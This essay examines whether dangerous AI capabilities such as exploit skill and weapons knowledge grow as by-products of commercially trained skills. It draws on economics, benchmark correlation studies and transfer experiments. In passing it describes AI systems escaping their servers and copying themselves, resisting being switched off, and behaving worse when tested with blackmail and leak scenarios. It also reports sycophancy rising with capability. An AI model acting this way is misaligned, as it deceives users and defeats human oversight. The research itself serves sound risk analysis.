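# Dangerous AI Capabilities as By-products of Commercial Demand

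## What makes a capability a by-product

AI developers sell access to general-purpose models, which can write prose and software and do many other kinds of work. Training these models develops some abilities that customers want and others that nobody asked for. A few of the latter could let a model, or a person using it, cause large-scale harm. Researchers call such an ability a *dangerous capability*. A *by-product capability* is one that grows because of training aimed at something else, and would have grown even if nobody had paid for it.

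If training a model in a profitable skill also gives it a dangerous one, a lack of buyers for the dangerous skill does not hold it back. This possibility matters to the argument that market demand limits risk. According to that argument, companies train models to do what customers pay for, and almost no customer pays for help with crippling a hospital's computers or growing a pathogen, so dangerous skills should stay weak, or trail far behind useful ones, unless somebody sets out to fund them.

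*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Five concern attack and influence: breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, persuading and manipulating them, political strategy, and acquiring or building weapons. The other four are long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used in the real world. Self-proliferation covers a model escaping from the computers that hold it, earning money and running copies of itself elsewhere. Code-breaking, which means defeating the encryption that keeps messages and payments secret, has no separate entry and is closest to breaking into computer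 systems.

The list leaves out abilities such as understanding text and browsing the internet, which would also help an attacker but are useful for nearly everything. It includes long-horizon planning, although almost any employer would probably want that too. We therefore cannot tell from the list whether a skill is in commercial demand.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its *propensity*). They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm (say, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), assuming someone misused it or it pursued goals its developers did not intend. They also warned that developers could produce such capabilities "without actively seeking" them; how often this happens depends on how models are trained.

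### How training turns into a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes how models are developed in stages. Developers first collect and filter data. In *pretraining*, they train the model to predict billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and audio, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about chemistry, programming, rhetoric and the AI industry, because this knowledge helps it predict the data. Developers can filter the data, but they cannot choose the base model's skills one by one.

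*Post-training* then turns the base model into something people will pay for. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples from a particular field. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores may come from people's ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, and either releases it to customers or uses it inside the company.

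According to the same review, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. That shift probably ties skill more closely to revenue, because developers choose post-training tasks deliberately, with products in mind. Even so, practice on a chosen task can also improve performance on tasks that nobody chose, an effect researchers call *transfer*.

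### Joint products and externalities

*Joint products* are goods that come from a single process, where making either one alone would cost as much as making both. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill gave the example of coal-gas and coke, which come from the same material in the same operation. He concluded that the cost of production determines only the sum of their prices, and that demand determines how much each contributes to that sum.

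In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall described an extreme case from the wool districts of Australia, where mutton had once sold for so little that wool had to cover almost the whole cost of producing both. Farmers still produced mutton because people wanted the wool.

Marshall also saw that producers can usually change the proportions. When foreign wool reached England, breeders selected sheep that put on good meat early, accepting somewhat poorer wool. He thought that if straw lost its value, farmers would try harder to grow wheat with more ear and less stalk. Producers have no reason to change the amount of a product that finds no buyer and costs nothing to get rid of, but Marshall considered such cases rare. An unsold skill in an AI model comes close to being one, since it adds little or nothing to the cost of running the model and requires no disposal.

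The comparison with sheep is imperfect because a farmer can sell the wool to one buyer and the mutton to another, whereas anyone with an account, including a criminal, can use all of a model's capabilities except those the developer manages to block.

A capability that no customer pays for can still harm someone, and the model's price may not reflect that harm. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the standard example of a polluter that considers only its direct costs and profits and ignores the neighbours' medical bills. Because the polluter's private cost is lower than the cost to society, it produces too much. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could sometimes solve the problem by bargaining, but,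 as Helbling explains, this requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. These conditions are far from met between the seller of a coding assistant and the patients of a hospital that someone uses it to attack a year later.

Some harm also hurts the seller, through lost reputation or fines. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, which bear the cost of accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. Competition generally pushed the companies to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profit, but the provider could invest too little because it did not receive the full benefit of its spending. Tsoy modelled only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, so the result covers the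 kind of harm that most easily hurts the seller.

### Carlsmith's reasons to expect planning

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) asked why anyone would build AI systems with two properties that he thought could make them hard to control. The first is *agentic planning*, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The second is *strategic awareness*, which means that those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop someone from switching it off.

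His main reason was usefulness. Much of what people want done, from running experiments to launching products, involves choosing actions by their likely results, with little room for trial and error. A system that cannot plan or does not understand what is going on around it will be of limited help.

He then suggested that, with the available techniques, the cheapest way to automate even a task that needs no planning might be to train one general system that plans and has a broad picture of the world, and then adapt it to each job. He also thought that a system trained on huge collections of internet text would be hard to keep ignorant of its own situation.

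Lastly, the properties might arise as by-products of a system's sophistication. Training a system hard enough on a task unlike planning, such as predicting text, might produce planning inside it, and its designers might not be able to tell. A system might also infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it.

Carlsmith used the word "incentives" for all of these, and explained his usage with an example about tables. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood. Then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Flammability here is a joint product. This broad usage suited Carlsmith's purpose, since he wanted to know whether such systems would come to exist. It is too broad for judging the market argument,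 because a buyer who wants planning and a buyer who merely puts up with it would react quite differently if someone offered a product without it.

He put the most weight on usefulness, and wrote that he would take substantial comfort from learning that planning and awareness gave systems no special advantage at the tasks people care about. His by-product route also depends on usefulness, because heavy optimisation is more likely to produce a way of processing information if it helps with many tasks, whether or not the designers want it. This blurs the line between capabilities that customers pay for and those that arise as by-products, since the most likely by-products are often capabilities that somebody would have paid for.

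Carlsmith had doubts about this argument. He thought that specialised systems might do much of the work without planning, and that the dangers of planning might lead firms to avoid it. He also noted that people who claim a machine must do a task the way humans do have often been wrong. In 2021 he could not say whether the text predictor GPT-3 or the game-playing system AlphaStar planned in the relevant sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI agents among the main types of general-purpose AI, and describes the extra software that developers build around models to let them plan ahead and pursue goals. So far, Carlsmith seems to have been right that developers would build systems that plan because they are useful.

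### The test and its four answers

A capability is a by-product if it would have improved about as much had nobody paid for it. Testing this means imagining the same developer with the same computing power and the same sales of everything else, but with no revenue from this capability, no internal use for it, and no training tasks included for its sake. Nobody outside a laboratory can retrain a leading model to check, and few inside one would spend the money, so the evidence is mostly indirect: correlations between test scores, experiments on transfer in smaller models, and developers' own accounts of what they trained for.

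Customers may pay for a capability, as they do for coding skill, in which case it would have grown less without their money. A developer may also fund a capability for its own use. AI development is the obvious candidate on Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities, since a company whose models can do AI research benefits even if it never sells that service.

The capability may instead come with improvements that customers pay for. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic (2026) reported that the company had not explicitly trained its model Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws as well as it does. They attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Finally, the capability may stay weak because it needs separate training that nobody funds. This would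 be true of a skill that depends on rare data, or on practice that no product requires.

The effect of a fall in demand on a capability depends on why the capability was developed. If customers buy the capability itself, developers stop working on it when customers lose interest. Customers have much less influence over what a developer builds for its own use. A capability that develops as a by-product of something else will keep growing as long as that other product sells. One that needs its own funding will stay weak until a government, a criminal group or a curious researcher funds it.

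A capability can also gain buyers later. Marshall mentions that people in the American West used to burn their straw, until manufacturers found new uses for it. Exploit skill already has some legitimate customers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it invited security professionals to join a programme for using the model in vulnerability research and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Under the test, such a capability is partly a by-product, and the useful question is how much of its growth would have happened without those buyers.

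### Changing the proportions

A capability can be a by-product and still be avoidable. Developers can try to prevent it, for example by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, judged this method promising, and possibly more effective against complex harms such as help with weapons than against simple ones such as offensive text. It also warned that limiting capabilities can conflict with commercial goals. It gave the example of strong coding systems, which legitimate users value highly but attackers could use in cyber operations.

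Developers can also attempt *unlearning*, further training meant to remove a skill from a finished model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the standard methods also make the model worse at ordinary science. Hazardous and harmless tasks in the same field share vocabulary, syntax and lines of reasoning, so training that reduces the model's ability to do the hazardous tasks also reduces its ability to do the harmless ones.

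A third approach separates the fields from the start of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents GRAM, a training method that isolates chosen capabilities so that a developer can supply different versions of a model to different users. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) on web text, code and scientific papers, plus material from four fields to be isolated: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM offered better trade-offs than data filtering, unlearning, or training a separate variant for each field, and isolation improved as the models got larger. The trend is encouraging, but leading commercial models are far larger than those tested, and the results do not yet show what trade-offs separating skills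 would involve in a commercial product.

While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber skill, that is, to lower it relative to the model's other abilities. Opus 4.7 is weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the experiments achieved. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests. These limit what users can get out of the model but do not remove the skill itself.

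### An illustration with numbers

These invented figures show how a firm might weigh the cost of removing a dangerous capability. Suppose that a unit of training adds 10 points of coding skill and 6 points of exploit skill, the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Customers pay 3 for each coding point and nothing for exploit skill, so the firm takes in 30. Removing the exploit skill would also remove 2 coding points, which would reduce revenue by 6. If the firm keeps the exploit skill, outsiders suffer harm of 50, and a tenth of that cost, 5, comes back to the firm.

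Removing the exploit skill would cost the firm 6 and leaving it in costs 5, so the firm leaves it in and ends up with 25 instead of 24. If the customers' payments measure what the coding is worth, this choice produces a loss of 20 for everyone taken together (30 minus 50), while removal would have produced a gain of 24. The firm made the choice to save 1, and nobody there wanted exploit skill.

If the firm bears a fifth of the harm, it compares a removal cost of 6 with a harm of 10, and removes the skill. It does so whenever its share is above 12 per cent, which is 6 divided by the total harm of 50. In general, the firm removes the skill when *sH* is greater than *pc*, where *s* is the share of the harm that the firm bears, *H* is the total harm, *p* is the price of a coding point and *c* is the number of coding points lost through removal. Society gains from removal whenever *H* is greater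 than *pc*. With *pc* at 6, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm will therefore leave the skill in when the total harm is between 6 and 60, even though society would gain from its removal.

| Case | Cost to the firm of removal | Harm the firm bears if the skill stays | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 5 | Leaves it in |
| Firm bears a fifth of the harm | 6 | 10 | Removes it |
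| Firm bears a tenth, but removal costs only 1 coding point | 3 | 5 | Removes it |
| Firm bears a fifth, and customers pay 1 per exploit point | 12 | 10 | Leaves it in |
| Training on code adds no exploit skill | Nothing to remove | 0 | Never acquires it |

Better removal techniques, like greater liability, can make it worthwhile for a firm to remove a dangerous capability, so research like the GRAM experiments is relevant to the economics. Customers who pay for the capability make removal less worthwhile. If security companies pay 1 for each exploit point, removal costs the firm 6 in lost coding revenue and another 6 in lost exploit revenue, and bearing a fifth of the harm is no longer enough to make the firm remove the capability.

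Real developers face a more complicated decision. Nobody knows *H* in advance, and a firm cannot lose more than it owns, however large the harm. Exploit skill also benefits outsiders. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them. A developer can also keep the skill but restrict who gets it, as Anthropic did when it first released the model only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers.

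The last row of the table shows the case where the market argument holds. If training on code adds no exploit skill, a firm would have to pay for separate training to get it, and it won't do so because that training brings in no revenue. But customers pay nothing for exploit skill in the starting case either. The only difference is that training on code adds 6 points of exploit skill in the starting case, and prices don't reflect that difference.

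## What correlations between test scores can show

The illustration with invented figures assumed that training on code adds exploit skill. The easiest evidence to gather on this comes from test scores. Hundreds of models have been tested on the same *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and anyone can check whether the models that do well on one also do well on another. They usually do, but it is much harder to establish why, and the market argument depends on the reason.

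### From many scores to one

The standard tool is *principal component analysis* (PCA). It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have an average of zero and the same spread, so that tests with widely scattered scores do not dominate the rest. PCA then gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores to get a single number. It chooses the weights that make this number vary as much as possible across models, subject to the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to one. Without this constraint, the variation could be increased simply by using larger weights. The resulting weighted sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

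Researchers usually report the share of the total variation that the first component captures. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, that share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For twelve tests, the share would be about 8 per cent if the tests were uncorrelated and 54 per cent if every pair correlated at 0.5. Researchers call a component a *general factor* when it is far larger than the others and gives every test a positive weight.

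### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used PCA to check whether tests that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first component captured 70.8 per cent of the variation (78.3 per cent for 27 base models), and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent, and for 12 tests at that level the formula above gives a first component of 70 per cent. The large first component therefore reflects how strongly the scores correlate, and doesn't show why they do.

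Ren and colleagues then compared the capabilities score with each safety test by *Spearman rank correlation*, which depends only on how each measure ranks the models. It is 100 per cent if both measures rank the models in the same order, −100 per cent if the orders are exactly opposite, and near zero if they are unrelated. They reversed a test's scoring where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

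| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model is better at recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model behaves less harmfully in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | The model less often repeats the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | The model knows less that is relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |
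| WMDP, chemistry | The model knows less that is relevant to chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cyber | The model knows less that is relevant to cyberattacks | −86.0% |

More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, yet they behaved worse in the adventure games and flattered users more. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge, and a model that answers more of its questions correctly counts as less safe. The minus signs in the last three rows therefore mean that hazardous knowledge rose with general capability. This correlation was stronger than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves. The correlations with the computing power used in training were about as strong, at −91.1 per cent for biology, −83.0 for chemistry and −85.7 for cyber.

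MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, which a developer can change in post-training without making the model less skilled. Their correlations with other test scores reflect how companies were training chat models at the time. The WMDP results bear more directly on by-product capabilities. They fit the idea that hazardous knowledge comes automatically with a better model, but they would look the same if developers had simply trained each new model on more biology, chemistry and security text. Many legitimate customers want models that know these subjects.

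Later audits found that links of this kind can depend heavily on the choice of metric and models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A score that counted correct labels on both kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of safe records labelled correctly, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16.

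The correlations also changed as Wang and colleagues tested more models. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine. Across seven models, passing harmless records on R-Judge and refusing to carry out harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They also cite Yu and colleagues' 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, which found recurring gaps between the behaviour that tests measure and the claims about risk that people base on those tests.

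There was some support for one of Ren and colleagues' results about propensity. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 with good behaviour). Wang and colleagues did not retest hazardous knowledge, but the WMDP correlations are strong enough, and come from enough models, that the instability Wang and colleagues found is unlikely to account for them.

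### Predicting complex skills from simple tests

If skills rise together, cheap tests of ordinary skills might predict skills that are dangerous or expensive to test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method for doing this with published models. A normal scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, and fitting one requires training a series of models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 existing base models from 21 families (sets of models that one developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes).

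PCA on these scores gave a first component with nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the top three together had about 97 per cent. Ruan and colleagues read them as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within a family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

*S* = *θ* log *C* + *ν*

Here *S* is the model's position on the component and *C* is the compute. The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. The second step relates a complex skill to the three components:

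logit(score) = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃

The logit turns a percentage into a number without upper or lower limits, so the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, flat near 0 and 100 and steep in the middle. The second equation has no family-specific terms and does not use *C*, so it also works for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve for agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, using models weaker than GPT-3.5. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, and programming ability contributed most to the prediction. They also found some skills that had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size followed a smooth curve, which was already visible in the scores of much smaller models.

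A government could use this to estimate how the next model will do on a test that is too costly or hazardous to run often. But the forecast holds only while developers keep training models in roughly the same way. If one of them stopped buying data for a particular skill, the equation would still predict improvement in that skill.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objected that the first component is largely a proxy for model size, as is the general factor in similar studies. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that adjusting every score in Kearns's data for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained only part of the correlation.

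This objection matters more for measuring reasoning than for studying by-products. When a developer builds a larger model for coding customers, the model also retains more biology as a by-product, as long as biology text is already in the training data. Data that a developer collects separately for each skill does not produce such by-products.

### Deep and contingent worlds

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes correlations between the benchmarks it tracks. The median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

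Epoch relies on this agreement in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Averaging would not work, because few models have taken all the tests and old tests become too easy to tell new models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved the problem by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together:

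score = *σ*(*a*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

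Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch also publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics, and there is a Cyber-ECI for cyber benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues knew that one number could not capture everything, and the index's prediction errors show where it fails. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models did the opposite. A multi-dimensional version of the index can account for this by giving each model several abilities, which each benchmark weights differently. But this version has many more unknowns to estimate from the same incomplete table of scores, so several quite different sets of abilities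 may fit about equally well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations of why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the *deep* world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the *contingent* world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes entirely different work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once.

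The two worlds have opposite implications for the market argument. In the deep world, every dangerous skill is a by-product of whatever the developer sells, while in the contingent world a skill without buyers does not improve. Yet benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, because in each one newer and better-funded models do better on every test.

Suppose a developer releases five models in succession. A model's coding score is 10 points plus 10 for each unit of coding data it receives. Its chemistry score is 5 points plus 5 for each unit of chemistry data. Nothing learned in one field helps in the other, and each year the developer can afford more data for both.

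| Model | Coding data | Chemistry data | Coding score | Chemistry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 50 | 35 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 80 | 65 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is 1, the highest possible. The first principal component of the two columns of scores accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variation, even though there is no transfer.

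Now suppose the chemistry customers leave. The developer trains a sixth model with 8 units of coding data and the same 12 units of chemistry data. It scores 90 in coding. A straight line fitted to the first five models predicts a chemistry score of about 73, but the model scores 65, as model 5 did.

Epoch warns that its own figures have this problem. Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks with results from a long period tend to show high correlations. Subtracting the trend over time helps, but in any given year the developers with the most money can still buy more of everything that raises scores.

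Epoch's evidence on which possibility is true comes from the second component of its principal component analysis (PCA) of the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every test a positive weight. The second, which Epoch named "Claudiness", was only slightly larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent (0.42 for The Agent Company, a simulated workplace), and negative weights to two tests of visual understanding (−0.35 and −0.28) and to the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

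Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were strong at that without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. If there were only one ability to improve, a company could not have produced that profile by choosing what to work on. Epoch treated this as weak evidence for the contingent world, which seems right given how small the component is. It thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to pay for these if general improvement brought the same skills. But training on such tasks might still improve a model's other skills. Epoch also suggested testing models on something unusual that nobody had trained them for, which researchers have since tried with board and card games.

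### Has the general factor weakened?

If developers have begun to specialise, the first component should shrink. To test this, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models into four periods and ran PCA on each, using the same four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
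| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared with them, separating the ability to search for a solution from the ability to recall facts. For comparison, the first component in tests of human intelligence typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores.

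Four models are too few to show this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Four models give at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can change the result a lot. The benchmarks were also nearing their ceilings. When all the models score above 90 per cent on a test, the remaining differences are due more to chance, which lowers correlations even if nobody has specialised.

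When Krakauer pooled the models and added them in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance. After he removed the trend over time, it still explained 81 per cent on the four benchmarks and 77 per cent on a set of five that included graduate-level science. So models that scored well for their release date in one subject tended to do so in the others. Progress over time alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, but large budgets would explain it as well as a general underlying ability would.

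The general factor also appears in larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu found 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation, even though the benchmarks ranged from science questions to paid professional work. Release date accounted for about half the differences between models on the leading factor.

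Zhu added a test that most of these studies lack. He hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict it from the other eleven, using either a single general score or several factors. Several factors predicted better under the statistical methods that fitted best, but the advantage was modest and reversed under another type of method. One dimension dominates the scores, but it probably leaves out something real. A dangerous skill might depend mostly on what is left out, and no general correlation would reveal that.

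### Training one skill and measuring another

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties with a transfer experiment, in which they train a copy of a model on one skill and then test both the original and the copy on a different skill. Both have the same size, age and pretraining data, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores. The sixth model in the example above amounts to such an experiment, and it showed no transfer even though the other five models' scores were perfectly correlated. An experiment can also show whether transfer runs in only one direction. Training on coding may improve mathematics without the reverse being true, and a correlation can't show this because it is the same in both directions.

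Mathematics has been the most common subject for these experiments because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics and found that the gains had not transferred to other fields for most of them. Those models differed in many ways, so the team ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. Other copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating solutions written by a larger model.

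The RL copy improved from 60.4 to 87.8 per cent on the mathematics test MATH500. It also improved from 29.7 to 40.6 on programming problems and from 42.6 to 57.7 on graduate-level science questions, though it had practised neither. Its score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2 to 70.0. A copy trained to imitate long worked solutions gained nearly as much in mathematics and more than 13 points in science, but its scores fell to 21.9 in programming and 42.3 in following instructions. The choice of training method seems to change the proportions of the abilities produced, much as Marshall's sheep breeders could change the proportions of wool and mutton.

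The RL copy's largest gain outside mathematics was on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about plans, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3 for the same starting model, rather than 10.7. Much of the gain in the earlier study may therefore reflect how the researchers ran the test, or a base model that did not give its answers in the expected form, rather than a new ability to plan.

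Cheng and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, because they gave the same training to two different models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google that had already been through post-training, on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier study. Training lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems.

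| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
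| WildGuardTest (refusing when it should) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Mathematics practice made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. That the scores moved in different directions is evidence against a single ability behind all these tests, while the 12-point rise in Qwen's planning score is evidence against entirely separate abilities. The last row, which concerns propensity, shows that Qwen became less reliable at refusing harmful requests after training that had nothing to do with them.

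Direct practice improved some skills more than transfer did. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its score on CodeContests reached 30.2, compared with 23.6 after training on mathematics alone. The extra problems added little to its score on LiveCodeBench, but they raised its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 33.1 to 46.2.

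To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after the mathematics training. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), and only about one response in eight used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts. They concluded that RL mostly changes which strategies a model tends to use. A strategy that is rewarded in mathematics training, such as reducing a problem to a simpler one, becomes more likely on other tasks too. This improves performance if the strategy works on those tasks, but lowers it if the strategy replaces one that the task needs.

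On this account, some of what looks like a new by-product skill was already in the base model. With one attempt per problem, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on AIME 2024 from about 16 to 33 per cent. With 1,024 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 90 per cent of the problems and the trained model 83 per cent. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised success at 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Still, a user who can try many times and recognise a success may get more from a base model than its single-attempt score suggests.

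Two other studies also found uneven transfer. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used RL to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on one field at a time: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics scores. Science scores rose somewhat after training on other fields, while logic and puzzle scores barely changed unless the model was trained on that same field. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but left programming and science scores roughly flat at every model size. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at one type of logic puzzle.

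Transfer between skills is therefore real but inconsistent, and neither of Epoch's worlds describes it well. The experiments leave much uncertain about commercial models, which are far larger and train on many kinds of task at once. Such broad training might encourage strategies that work on almost any task, which would make transfer stronger than in these studies. It might also mean that developers have already trained their models directly on most of the skills in which the models improve. None of the experiments measured hacking or weapons skills. To test for transfer to exploit skill, researchers could train a large model on ordinary software work, leave out every security task, and compare its attacks with those it produced before the training.

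## Cyber skill and the market for coding

Anthropic has come close to running that experiment on a commercial model. It says it avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks, and it then published results on how well the model attacked software. Those results bear on a dispute that began three months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, largely because of the model's hacking skill.

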